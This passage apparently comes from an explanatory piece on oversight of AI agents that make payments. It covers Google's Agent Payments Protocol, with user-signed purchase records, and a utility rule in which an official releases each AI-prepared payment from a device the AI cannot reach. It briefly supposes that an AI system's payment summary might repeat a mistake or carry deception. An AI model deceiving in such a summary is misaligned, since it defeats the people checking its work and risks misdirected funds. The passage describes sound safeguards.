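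Industry standards go further in some respects, but they are voluntary. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, users digitally sign a record of what an agent may buy, so that others can later check what the users agreed to.

The utility can set its own stricter rule, under which the AI system prepares each payment and an official releases it from a device the system can't reach. The official should check the account number against the supplier's contract rather than rely on the AI system's summary, which would repeat any mistake or deception in the payment.
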